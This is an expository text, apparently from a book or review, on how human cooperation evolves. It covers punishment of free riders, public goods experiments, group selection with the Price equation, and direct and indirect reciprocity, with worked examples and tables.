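Under stern judging and similar norms, people who refuse to help lose out because others later refuse to help them. In costly punishment, the punisher gives something up to make the offender worse off, for instance by beating him or seizing one of his animals. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) offered it as an answer to the problem they had found with reciprocity in groups, since punishment can target the offender alone.

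Fehr, Gächter, Gintis and the economist Samuel Bowles turned the idea into a claim about human psychology. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002), in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, use "strong reciprocity" for a tendency to cooperate when others are fair and to punish those who don't cooperate. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, suggest that many people will punish even when it leaves them with lower fitness than the rest of their group. This goes further than saying that threats work, because a tendency to carry out threats at a loss should itself die out.

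### How large a fine must be

In the six-player public goods game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who holds back saves c − b/n = 0.5. Let f be the average loss per round that punishment causes a player who holds back, and a the average loss it causes a contributor, by mistake or out of spite. Contributing then pays if

f − a > c − b/n.

If nobody punishes contributors, an average loss of just over 0.5 is enough, such as a fine of 0.6 every time or a fine of 6 one time in ten. In a group of twenty the loss has to exceed 0.85, but it never has to exceed c, however large the group. Strict reciprocity, by contrast, quickly became harder to sustain as groups grew.

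The benefit b matters here only because part of it comes back to the contributor. Suppose an act, such as a painful initiation, costs 1 and benefits nobody. If those who refuse lose more than 1 on average from punishment, everyone will keep performing the act, although they would all be better off without it. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise any costly behaviour, good or bad, if people also punish those who fail to punish, hence the "anything else" in their title. Punishment can therefore explain why a norm lasts but not why it is useful. For that, Boyd and Richerson look to competition between groups.

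### The second-order free rider

Punishers have to pay for the fines they impose. Suppose each punisher spends 0.1 to take 0.3 from every player who holds back, a one-to-three ratio that many experiments use. If all six players punish, anyone who holds back loses 1.5, which is more than enough to deter them. But if 5 per cent of contributions fail by accident, each punisher fines an average of 0.25 players per round, at a cost of 0.025. A second-order free rider, who contributes but leaves the punishing to others, saves that 0.025.

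Second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, save only a twentieth of what a player gains by not contributing when nobody punishes. But in a well-mixed population nothing offsets this saving, so punishers slowly become rarer. Once they make up less than a third of the population, the average loss from not contributing falls below 0.5 and contributions collapse too. If contributions never failed, punishers and second-order free riders would earn the same, but punishers could still disappear through drift.

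Punishment is also hard to start. A single punisher facing five players who never contribute spends 0.5 a round to fine them all, but each loses only 0.3, which is too little to make contributing worthwhile. Fining players who don't punish would help, but somebody would have to pay for those fines too.

Punishers do better if people interact mainly with their neighbours. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, simulated players on a grid who copied more successful neighbours. Contributors who punished and contributors who didn't soon formed separate clusters, with refusers in between. Refusers overran the clusters that didn't punish, and punishers then replaced the refusers, so punishers never had to beat second-order free riders directly. They won only when fines were large enough relative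 to the cost of imposing them, and the last stage, after the refusers had died out, took an extremely long time.

### Punishing together

Most models have each punisher act alone and fine every offender. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that real people tend to talk first and act only when enough others agree. In their model, 18 people form a group that lasts 25 rounds on average:

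1. At the start, punishers pay a small cost to signal that they are willing to punish.
2. If enough others signal too, the punishers contribute and fine whoever does not. Otherwise they do neither.
3. Anyone who has been fined contributes from then on, for as long as the punishing continues.

The cost of punishing also falls when more people punish together. A lone punisher bears a cost of 1.5c. Four people punishing together bear about 0.09c each, which adds up to about a quarter of the lone punisher's cost.

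Second-order free riders lose their advantage in any group with exactly as many punishers as the threshold requires. If one punisher stops, the rest stop too, and that person loses the benefits of cooperation. In larger coalitions, each punisher would still do better to leave the punishing to others. Selection therefore produces a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers. Players who contribute to avoid the first fine but never punish can spread in this mixture, but they replace the players who had waited to be fined, so the number of punishers stays about the same.

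When groups form at random, punishers still cannot spread from very small numbers. They can if relatedness within groups is 0.07 (a rough estimate for hunter-gatherers), the benefit is four times the cost, and a punisher needs no more than three others to join in. If the benefit is only twice the cost, rare punishers fail even with this relatedness. Without punishment, relatedness that low would sustain contributions only if the benefit were about eight times the cost. With a threshold of four punishers in a group of 18, groups get about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds make possible.

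An agreement to punish can be harder to break than an agreement to cooperate. Someone who breaks a promise to contribute gains 0.5 in the six-player game, while a punisher loses by dropping out if the coalition cannot do without them. This weakens the objection in *When Punishment Pays* that if everyone can agree to punish, they could simply agree to cooperate and would not need punishment. However, signalling a willingness to punish has to be costly, or people would claim to be punishers and then leave the punishing to others.

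### Paying into a fund

People can also pay into a fund in advance so that somebody else does the punishing, as taxpayers do for a police force. Some people free-ride on the fund itself by contributing to the common good but not to the fund. Karl Sigmund and colleagues showed mathematically in 2010 that a fund is more stable than individual punishment only if it fines these people too.

Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, tested whom a fund should fine first. Groups of four played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, members could also pay up to nine tokens into a fund that fined the worst offenders until its money ran out. When each token bought one token's worth of fines, contributions to the public good were high only if the fund fined people who had not paid into it before fining those who had not contributed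 to the public good. A fund that started with non-contributors ran short because paying into it was not worthwhile. When each token bought three tokens' worth of fines, the order no longer mattered, as long as the fund fined non-payers at some point.

The successful groups earned no more than the others. They kept paying into the fund after everybody was contributing in full, and the surplus was wasted.

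Punishment funds can also be used against contributors. In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021), players who held back could set up a rival fund to fine those who contributed. With groups of nine and an even starting mixture of strategies, the contributors' fund won if both the common good and the fund gave a high return. If the fund was effective but the common good returned little, players who contributed nothing and punished contributors took over the population. This is an example of Boyd and Richerson's "anything else", but here it arose by selection instead of being assumed.

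### Punishment that pays the punisher

A punisher who stays in the same group may get back the money spent on punishing. Suppose it costs 1 to fine a player who then contributes for the rest of the game. Each contribution is worth b/n to every member, so with b = 3 the punisher recovers the cost after two rounds in a group of six, seven rounds in a group of twenty, and a hundred rounds in a group of 300.

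*When Punishment Pays* calculates the return on punishment in a typical experiment, with groups of three, contributions that double in value and fines that take three tokens from the offender for each token the punisher spends. If the offender responds to each token lost by making extra contributions with a net cost of one token, one token spent on punishment leads to nine extra tokens of contributions, and the punisher gets six tokens back. Even if the offender retaliates and both lose equally, the punisher gets two back. These estimates are generous because they assume that enough rounds remain and that the offender responds this fully.

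Part of the second-order problem remains. A player gains by punishing if nobody else will, but gains more if somebody else does it. Punishers and non-punishers should therefore coexist, with punishers making up about two thirds of the population for one set of experimental payoffs. Henrich and Boyd (2001), however, say that this kind of punishment may spread at first but cannot become more than modestly common. But in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) found that modest punishment could produce a good deal of cooperation without any competition between groups.

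Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, paid bystanders directly to punish and found that the people punished then contributed less to others. Their explanation is that offenders normally learn from a fine what others disapprove of, but find that message less convincing if the punisher profits. Participants did not anticipate this and chose to reward severe punishment, which made their own groups poorer.

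### What people do in experiments

Fehr and Gächter (1999) found in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that people punish free riders more heavily the further they fall below the group's standard. Their best-known study, from 2002, removed any chance for punishers to get something back. Students played for real money in groups of four and changed partners every round, so a punisher never met the same offender again. Contributions rose over time when punishment was possible and fell when it was not. More than four in five participants punished at least once, and about three quarters of the fines were imposed by above-average contributors on below-average contributors.

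Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment, and it is the main evidence for strong reciprocity. But the groups earned less with punishment than without it. Punishers are also not always the cooperative people the theory describes. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) cites a one-round public goods game in which free riders punished as much as contributors did.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each member had 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed earned each of the four members 0.4 tokens. Members could then spend up to ten tokens on fining each of the others, and every token spent took three from the person fined. Keeping all 20 tokens left a member 12 tokens better off than contributing them all, so full contribution was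 worthwhile only if the group spent at least four more tokens on fining a complete free rider than on fining a full contributor.

In some cities, people spent almost as much on fining contributors as on fining free riders. Average contributions, out of 20, show what followed:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
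| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions were lower in cities with more punishment of people who had contributed at least as much as their punisher (a rank correlation of −0.90). Revenge probably explains much of this punishment. The fines were anonymous, but people who had just been fined spent more on fining contributors, who were the most likely to have fined them.

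Punishment of contributors was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. The study had only one group of students per city, so it's hard to tell which features of a society matter. But it does show that results from places like Boston or Zurich, where most of the students in earlier research came from, do not hold everywhere.

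Two experiments from the same year produced results that seemed to conflict on whether punishment is worth its cost. Anna Dreber and colleagues had students in Boston play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a three-quarters chance of another round after each one. Some students could also pay 1 to take 4 from their partner. With this option, cooperation rose from 21 to 52 per cent in one version of the game and from 43 to 60 per cent in another. Average earnings did not rise, and the players who earned the most hardly ever punished. But in pairs, a player can already retaliate by refusing to help, so punishment adds less than it does in a larger group.

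Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the short games, punishment did not raise earnings, because groups paid for fines early on and had little time to benefit. In the long games, groups with punishment contributed a lot and rarely imposed fines after the first few rounds, and they earned more than groups without it.

### When punishment makes groups richer

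Experiments like these differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say why their results differ. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game together, including the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the price of fines and whether people could chat. They tested 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions, half with punishment and half without.

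Welfare here runs from 0, what a group earns if nobody contributes, to 1, what it earns if everyone contributes fully. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent but lowered welfare from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second, which repeated each set of conditions 8 to 12 times, contributions rose from 74 to 82 per cent and welfare fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though that drop could just barely be due to chance.

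The effects of punishment varied widely around these averages. At one extreme in the second wave, punishment cut welfare from 0.72 to 0.40, and at the other it raised it from 0.63 to 0.81. Communication was the best predictor of punishment's effect, more than three times as important as any other factor. Punishment worked better when people could chat and when they could reward each other. Longer games made punishment more effective only if people could communicate, and less so if they could see what others had earned.

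That last finding is hard to reconcile with the results of Gächter, Renner and Sefton, whose participants could not talk. However, their games lasted 50 rounds and their groups had only three members, so there was more time for the gains from a fine to build up and fewer people to share them.

In Alsobay and colleagues' statistical model, the size of a fine relative to what it cost the punisher made almost no difference to the predictions. This fits poorly with the calculation in *When Punishment Pays*, where the punisher's return is proportional to the size of the fine. Alsobay and colleagues warn that the model may have missed a real effect. Still, it predicted the second wave better than any of the 553 human forecasters, and the 53 academics among them did about as well as if they had guessed the average every time.

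The importance of communication fits the idea that punishment works when people coordinate it. But the experiment doesn't show what people used the chat for. They may have agreed on whom to fine, or they may have agreed to contribute, which would have left little need for fines.

### Outside the laboratory

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that these experiments show only that people will punish when an experimenter gives them a cheap, safe and anonymous way to do it, not that costly punishment keeps cooperation going in real communities. He found little sign of such punishment in the anthropological record. People in small societies mostly respond to free riders with gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which demand little of the punisher, and when they do turn to violence they usually agree on it first.

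The best reply comes from a study of the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who have no central government and raid neighbouring peoples. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) examined 88 recent raids. A typical raid involved several hundred warriors, most of whom were not related and did not deal with each other day to day. Each ran a substantial risk of death for gains that went to the whole community, so they were strongly tempted to stay at the back or go home. Some did, and their communities punished cowards and deserters with collective beatings and fines.

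The evidence comes from interviews with herdsmen. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Mathew spent nine and a half months in the field and recruited the herdsmen in a town near the ethnic border because the surrounding settlements were too dangerous. Their accounts are good evidence that the Turkana punish deserters, but they can't show how many more people would desert without punishment.

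The Turkana findings also answer only part of Guala's objection. The Turkana do punish free riders physically, in groups far too large for a single punisher to recover what they lose by punishing. But the community punishes them together, which is much closer to the model of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles than to experiments in which a student anonymously fines a stranger.

Even when people punish together, we still need to explain why anyone joins in. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, gave Turkana participants short stories about people who had broken rules or failed to enforce them. Participants wanted people who shirked their part in sanctioning to be punished, along with those who sanctioned irresponsibly. Punishing shirkers would discourage second-order free riding, and punishing irresponsible sanctioners would discourage the kind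 of punishment that ruined cooperation in Athens and Muscat. These responses suggest that punishers also have a reputation to protect, although what people say about a story is weaker evidence than what they do to a neighbour.

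## Group selection: competition between groups

Punishment can hold almost any norm in place, so it doesn't explain why so many norms benefit the people who follow them. Boyd and Richerson explain this by competition between groups. Darwin had proposed something similar for tribes, but he also saw a problem with the idea. The bravest men would die in battle more often than the rest and leave fewer children, so bravery ought to become rarer within every tribe, even if brave tribes win.

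### The dispute up to the 1990s

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals breed less than they could when food is short, because groups that overbreed eat all their food and die out. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* calls this the "old" type of group selection and notes that it is flawed because an animal that breeds without restraint leaves more offspring than its neighbours, so restraint disappears from the group.

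Maynard Smith tested the idea in 1964 with a model of imaginary mice that live in haystacks. A few mice start a colony in each haystack, their descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice mix and start new colonies. He assumed that selfish mice take over any haystack that has even one selfish founder. Unselfish mice could then last only if colonies had very few founders and hardly any mice moved between them.

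George Williams argued in 1966 that biologists should not explain a trait by its benefit to the group if its benefit to the individual is enough to explain it. For example, a bird may lay fewer eggs than it could because it can't feed more chicks. Williams also proposed a test. A group grows faster if it produces more daughters than sons, so group selection should lead to an excess of females, and he knew of no good example. A year later Hamilton described mites and parasitic wasps with such an excess. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober later counted these as evidence for group selection by Williams's standard, and in 1992 Williams agreed. By then biologists argued less about whether group selection could happen than about how often it was strong enough to matter.

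### Change within groups and between groups

George Price, an American chemist who had taught himself population genetics, published an equation in the early 1970s that separates the two effects Darwin had noticed. Let pᵢ be the share of helpers in group i, wᵢ the average number of offspring its members have, and w̄ the average for the whole population. If Δ means the change over one generation, then

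w̄Δp = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(wᵢΔpᵢ).

The covariance is the change between groups, and it is positive if groups with more helpers have more offspring per member. The last term is the average change within groups, with more productive groups counting for more. The equation holds whatever causes the differences, so it can't show that group selection has occurred.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 individuals, and each individual would have one offspring if nobody helped. Each helper gives up one offspring (c = 1) to create three more (b = 3), which the whole group shares equally.

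| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers at the start | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Offspring per helper | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.46 |
| Offspring per refuser | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.54 |
| Total offspring | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Helpers among the offspring | 86.8% | 2.5% | 61.5% |

In both groups, each refuser has one more offspring than each helper, so the share of helpers falls within each group. It still rises in the population as a whole because most helpers live in the group that grows faster. The Price equation splits this overall rise into a gain of 16 percentage points from selection between groups and a loss of 4.5 from selection within them.

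More generally, the change between groups in this example is b − c times the variance between groups, and the loss within groups is c times the variance within them. Let F be the share of all the variance that lies between groups, which geneticists write as F_ST. Helpers gain overall if (b − c)F > c(1 − F), which simplifies to

F > c/b.

F is 0 if all groups have the same share of helpers and 1 if every group is all helpers or all refusers. Here it is 0.64, well above the one third required when b = 3 and c = 1. This requirement is the familiar condition with F in place of relatedness, so biologists disagree about whether group selection is a separate mechanism. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, trace the condition to Hamilton and stress that it assumes fixed costs and benefits that add up.

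### Why groups must re-form or split

The helpers' success doesn't last if the two groups stay apart. The next table continues the example, with no limit on how large the groups can grow:

| Generation | Helpers in A | Helpers in B | Helpers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 2.5% | 61.5% |
| 3 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 72.7% |
| 6 | 50.9% | 0.0% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

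After three generations nearly everybody belongs to group A, so A has almost no other group left to outgrow. From then on, the outcome depends on the refusers inside A.

Something therefore has to keep creating groups that differ. In 1975 Wilson pointed out that a group can be any set of individuals who affect one another for part of their lives and then disperse, as Maynard Smith's mice did. If the helpers and refusers in the example mixed every generation and formed new groups as different as the first two, helpers would keep gaining.

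But new groups will not differ that much by chance. If n individuals come together at random, F averages 1/n, and the condition becomes b/n > c. This is Fletcher and Doebeli's weak altruism again, where each helper's own share of the benefit covers the cost. Strong altruism needs groups that differ by more than chance, which can happen when relatives stay together. Movement may also produce such groups. In the simulations of *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, individuals moved about in groups that kept merging and breaking up. They sorted themselves well enough for cooperation to evolve, without recognising one another.

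### Traulsen and Nowak's model

Splitting is another way to renew the differences. In 2006 Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak worked out when it is enough, for a population of m groups with at most n members each:

1. Individuals play the donation game within their group. One of them then reproduces, with better odds for those who earned more.
2. The offspring joins its parent's group.
3. If the group now has more than n members, a random member usually dies. Occasionally the group instead splits in two at random, and another group dies out to make room.

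Only individuals reproduce, but groups of helpers grow faster and so split more often. Traulsen and Nowak got a simple result by assuming that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly (weak selection) and that groups rarely split. When splits are rare, one type has nearly always taken over a group before it divides, so the competition is between groups made up entirely of helpers and groups made up entirely of refusers.

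A single new helper then has to succeed twice. Its descendants must first take over its own group, which would happen with probability 1/n by luck alone. Selection reduces this chance, in proportion to c(n − 1) + b, because refusers do better in a mixed group. The new group of helpers must then replace the other m − 1 groups. Luck alone would give it a chance of 1/m, and selection increases this in proportion to (b − c)(m − 1). Helping has better than neutral odds if the increase is larger than the reduction:

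(b − c)(m − 1) > c(n − 1) + b.

Rearranging gives b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), and with many groups this is very nearly

b/c > 1 + n/m.

With b = 3 and c = 1, n must be less than 2m, so twenty groups could have up to about 40 members each, or 35 by the more exact version. Large groups are bad for helpers because a lone helper has more refusers to replace. Having many groups favors helpers because the advantage of groups that help has more time to take effect. The same condition lets rare helpers spread and common helpers keep refusers out, so there is no tipping point.

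Both assumptions, that payoffs have little effect on reproduction and that groups rarely split, favour the helpers. A lone helper would almost never take over its group if payoffs strongly affected reproduction. If groups split often, many would still contain both helpers and non-helpers when they split, so their daughter groups would differ less.

Migration is a more serious problem, because a refuser who moves into a group of helpers can start taking it over. Let z be the chance that a newborn moves to another group, divided by the chance that a full group splits when it gains a member. When both chances are small, Traulsen and Nowak's condition becomes

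b/c > 1 + z + n/m.

With b = 3 and c = 1, equal chances (z = 1) mean that helpers win only if n is less than m. If newborns are twice as likely to move as full groups are to split, helpers lose however many groups there are. Because splitting is rare, even a little migration can have this effect. If a full group splits at one birth in 1,000, helpers lose when two in every 1,000 newborns migrate.

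These helpers help everyone in their group, whatever the others do. Conditional helpers may withstand more migration. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) analyses repeated public goods games with random migration and concludes that conditional altruists can spread when rare at realistic group sizes and migration rates. Cooperation in such a model depends partly on reciprocity, while the group structure brings the first reciprocators together.

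### Why culture might succeed where genes fail

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich accept that migration mixes genes too thoroughly for genetic group selection to explain cooperation in large human groups. They argue that norms are different, because a migrant brings their genes along but can adopt the new group's customs.

A small model shows how copying the majority can keep groups different despite migration. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of its neighbour follow some norm, and a tenth of each group moves to the other every generation. If children inherit the norm from their parents, the shares are 54 and 46 per cent after ten generations. If each young person instead copies the majority of three random members of the group they live in, the shares are 94 and 6 per cent after ten generations, so the groups differ more than at the start.

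Copying the majority in this way is called conformist learning. Even with it, the difference disappears in the same model if more than a sixth of each group moves every generation. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a review of how migrants adopt new cultures, also notes that migration without such adoption breaks down the differences between groups. Conformity protects harmful norms as well as helpful ones, and it works against any norm that is still rare. So it can't explain how a group first acquires a useful norm, which may take luck, persuasion or a good idea.

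Sanctions also keep groups different, and they reduce what helpers lose inside the group. If refusers are fined as much as they save by refusing, the within-group term in Price's equation is zero for helping itself, so even a slight advantage for helping groups is enough to favour helping. Punishers still lose something by imposing fines, but the loss is small when few people offend (0.025 per round in the six-player example). Henrich and Boyd argued that even a weak tendency to conform could outweigh a loss that small. *Why humans might help strangers* makes a broader comparison with the major transitions in evolution, several of which depended on suppressing conflict at the lower level.

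Norms can spread between groups in three ways. Groups with better norms may survive and grow while others break up. People may copy the customs of more successful neighbours, or they may move to groups where life is better. Copying and moving can spread norms much faster than groups dying out, though some critics deny that either is group selection.

### Extinct clans in New Guinea

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson asked whether group extinction, the slowest of these routes, was fast enough to matter. They collected ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea. According to Peter Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of groups died out per generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Among the Mae Enga, one of the best documented peoples, 18 per cent of clans died out every 25 years. This usually happened when a clan lost a war and most of its members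 went to live with relatives in other clans.

Soltis and colleagues estimated that, at such rates, a norm that benefits its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose 16.7 per cent of groups without the norm die out each generation, groups with it never do, and the surviving groups fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The norm takes 24 generations, or about 600 years, to go from a tenth of groups to nine tenths. That is fast enough to affect the slow growth of societies since the start of farming, but far too slow to explain customs that changed within a century or two.

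Turchin objects that these groups were mostly clans, and that the clans that fought each other shared an ethnicity and a language. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole peoples rarely replaced one another. Wars between clans could favour a norm only if the warring clans differed in it. Turchin thinks that rugged terrain kept the fighting local, and that competition between peoples was much stronger on open land such as the Eurasian steppe. Refugees from defeated clans raise another doubt, because those who keep their old customs bring them into the clans that take them in.

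### Cultural and genetic differences

In 2009, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared how much neighbouring populations differ in culture and in genes. They calculated cultural F_ST from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. Between neighbours, cultural F_ST was about ten times as high as genetic estimates of F_ST.

That is good evidence that group selection has more variation to act on in culture than in genes. It is less clear whether that variation follows group boundaries. Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, call for analyses that take geography into account. If beliefs changed gradually from village to village across a continent, drawing a line anywhere on the map would produce two "groups" with a positive F_ST, even though beliefs did not change abruptly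 at the line. Countries also have schools, laws and broadcasters that make their citizens more alike, so they may be a poor guide to the societies in which most human evolution took place.

### Kenyan herders

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied societies that fit the theory better. The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana herd livestock in northern Kenya, compete for pasture and water, and raid each other's cattle. If competition between culturally different groups shaped their norms, people should feel obliged to help strangers from culturally similar groups and less obliged to help those from culturally different ones.

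Researchers asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about topics such as raiding, crime and family life. The average F_ST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between different peoples. For comparison, the largest genetic F_ST in a recent study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Congo was 0.002.

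Help with b = 3 and c = 1 would need a difference of one third, and even 0.215 is below that. Without sanctions, a difference of 0.215 could favour only help worth more than about 4.7 times its cost. At 0.087, the smallest difference between two peoples, the help would have to be worth more than about 11.5 times its cost. Handley and Mathew assume that sanctions, such as the Turkana's punishment of cowards, are already in place.

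Participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan in the same ethnic group, or another ethnic group, and each participant heard only one version. As F_ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would endorse the cooperative act fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding predicted the answers best.

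The stories measure what people approve of, which may differ from what they do. The statistical evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 759 participants because, with one exception for the Rendille, everyone who heard about a stranger from another people was assigned the same average F_ST. The result therefore largely shows that people favour their own ethnic group. Long hostility could produce this preference and also keep the groups' customs different, without any selection between groups.

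Distance is also hard to rule out, since its correlation with F_ST was 0.93. Handley and Mathew reply that for raiding norms, the best predictor, the correlation was only 0.63. They also argue that self-interest within groups can't easily explain the norms. In one Turkana area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men, and elders try to negotiate peace, yet the norms still favour raiding other peoples while forbidding raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana.

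The Rendille are the exception, as they endorsed helping the Samburu more often than helping another Rendille clan, although they are culturally closer to other Rendille. They are few and militarily weak, and they depend on the Samburu's friendship. Beheim and Bell point out that the condition F > c/b applies when help has a fixed cost and benefit, but in trade a partner is often valuable because they have something the other side lacks. Where people mainly trade with their neighbours, large cultural differences may therefore go together with generosity towards outsiders.

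## How much each route requires people to know

The Kenyan herders could decide how to treat a stranger knowing only the stranger's clan or people. Reciprocators need to know what particular individuals have done. The table compares the five routes for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Route | What helpers must know | About whom | Source | Threshold | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Who is a relative, or nothing if relatives live nearby | Possible recipients | Cues such as a shared nest | r > 1/3 | Competition between relatives |
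| Direct reciprocity | What the partner did last time | Regular partners | Own memory | w > 1/3 | Mistakes, short partnerships, large groups |
| Indirect reciprocity | The recipient's reputation | Anyone they may meet | Observation, gossip or a record | q > 1/3 | Blame for justified refusals, conflicting opinions |
| Punishment | Who held back, and who failed to punish | Group members | Observation and discussion | Average loss above 0.5 in a group of six | Second-order free riders, fines on contributors |
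| Group selection | At most, who belongs to the group | Possible recipients | Local customs | F > 1/3 | Migration |

Four of the thresholds equal c/b, but of the quantities that must exceed them, only q measures knowledge. Relatedness and differences between groups matter whether or not anyone is aware of them, and w is the chance of another meeting.

### Remembering partners and remembering everyone

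A tit-for-tat player has to remember the last act of each regular partner. In a village of 150 people with ten partners each, that makes 1,500 memories. If all villagers instead form their own opinions of everybody else, each holds 149 opinions and the village holds 22,350. In a town of 1,500 people, also with ten partners each, there would be 15,000 memories of partners but about 2.2 million opinions.

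*Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* argues that direct reciprocity also becomes impractical in large, well-connected populations, and that memory limits then create a role for substitutes such as reputation. But reputation reduces how much each person must track only if people share it. A shared record needs one entry per person, or 150 for the village. When Ann helps Ben, one entry changes, whereas private assessment may require 148 onlookers to see and judge the act. Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026), in *A model of local and global reciprocity*, point out that public reputations also let people judge strangers they have never observed.

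People need to know the least when they can look up the record. If it exists only in conversation, villagers don't have to judge every act themselves, but they still have to remember each person's reputation.

### Own experience or hearsay

People often know someone both from their own dealings and from that person's dealings with others. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) models players who hold one opinion, good or bad, of each other player and help those they think good. Direct reciprocators revise their opinion of a player only after their own games with that player, while indirect reciprocators also revise it after the player's games with others. Both store the same amount of information, but in a population of 50, an indirect reciprocator has a 98 per cent chance of having heard something new about a partner since they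 last met.

Players see their own games correctly, but misread other people's acts with probability m. As before, w is the chance that the same two players meet again. Direct reciprocity can sustain full cooperation if w is at least c/b. For indirect reciprocity in a population of n, the minimum is

w = c/(b + (n − 2)[(1 − 2m)b − c]).

With 50 players, b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum values of w are:

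| Acts that onlookers misread | Direct reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.014 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.079 |
| 34% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 35% | 0.33 | Impossible |

Without errors, indirect reciprocity requires a one-third chance that a player will play again with anybody, so the same two people rarely need to meet twice. Indirect reciprocity has the advantage as long as onlookers misread fewer than a third of acts. Above that rate it fails abruptly, because the term in square brackets becomes negative and the formula multiplies it by 48.

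Own experience does better in the last two rows partly because the model assumes it is free of errors. When Schmid and colleagues applied the same error rate to both sources, direct reciprocity never worked where indirect reciprocity failed. Whenever a mixture of the two could sustain full cooperation, one of them could do so alone.

In evolutionary simulations with 50 players, direct reciprocity did better than indirect reciprocity when people played many games, even if onlookers never made mistakes, and worse when they played only a few. If half the population never helps, and the other half always returns help and forgives half of all refusals, then with b = 3 and c = 1 everyone earns 0.75 under direct reciprocity after many rounds. Under indirect reciprocity the refusers still earn 0.75, but the reciprocators earn only 0.58, because they sometimes think badly of each other for having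 refused to help a refuser. Indirect reciprocators therefore need to be more common than direct reciprocators before they can earn more than refusers. For the same reason, they suffer more when random experimentation keeps many different strategies in the population.

When players could choose their source of information, they mostly used hearsay if it was reliable and they played a moderate number of games. They used their own experience if hearsay was unreliable and they played many games. They stopped helping if hearsay was unreliable and they played few.

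Upstream reciprocity requires even less knowledge, since people only have to remember how somebody last treated them. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, added it to the model and found that it can sustain cooperation under the same condition as direct reciprocity, w > c/b. But in a population of 50 with b = 3, c = 1 and very long games, upstream reciprocators can forgive at most 4 per cent of refusals without undermining cooperation, compared with two thirds under direct reciprocity, and the limit falls further as the population grows. In simulations where people mostly imitated each other and rarely tried new strategies, making upstream reciprocity available often led to widespread refusal, even in conditions that favoured cooperation.

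### Unknown reputations

In the simple model behind q > c/b, donors may not know a recipient's reputation. Under norms such as stern judging, the observers who judge the donor also need to know it. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Mitsuhiro Nakamura and Naoki Masuda modelled donors and observers who may both lack this information. They tested all 64 second-order assessment rules that also cover recipients of unknown reputation, each with all eight possible action rules. Cooperation was stable only when donors helped everyone except those known to be bad.

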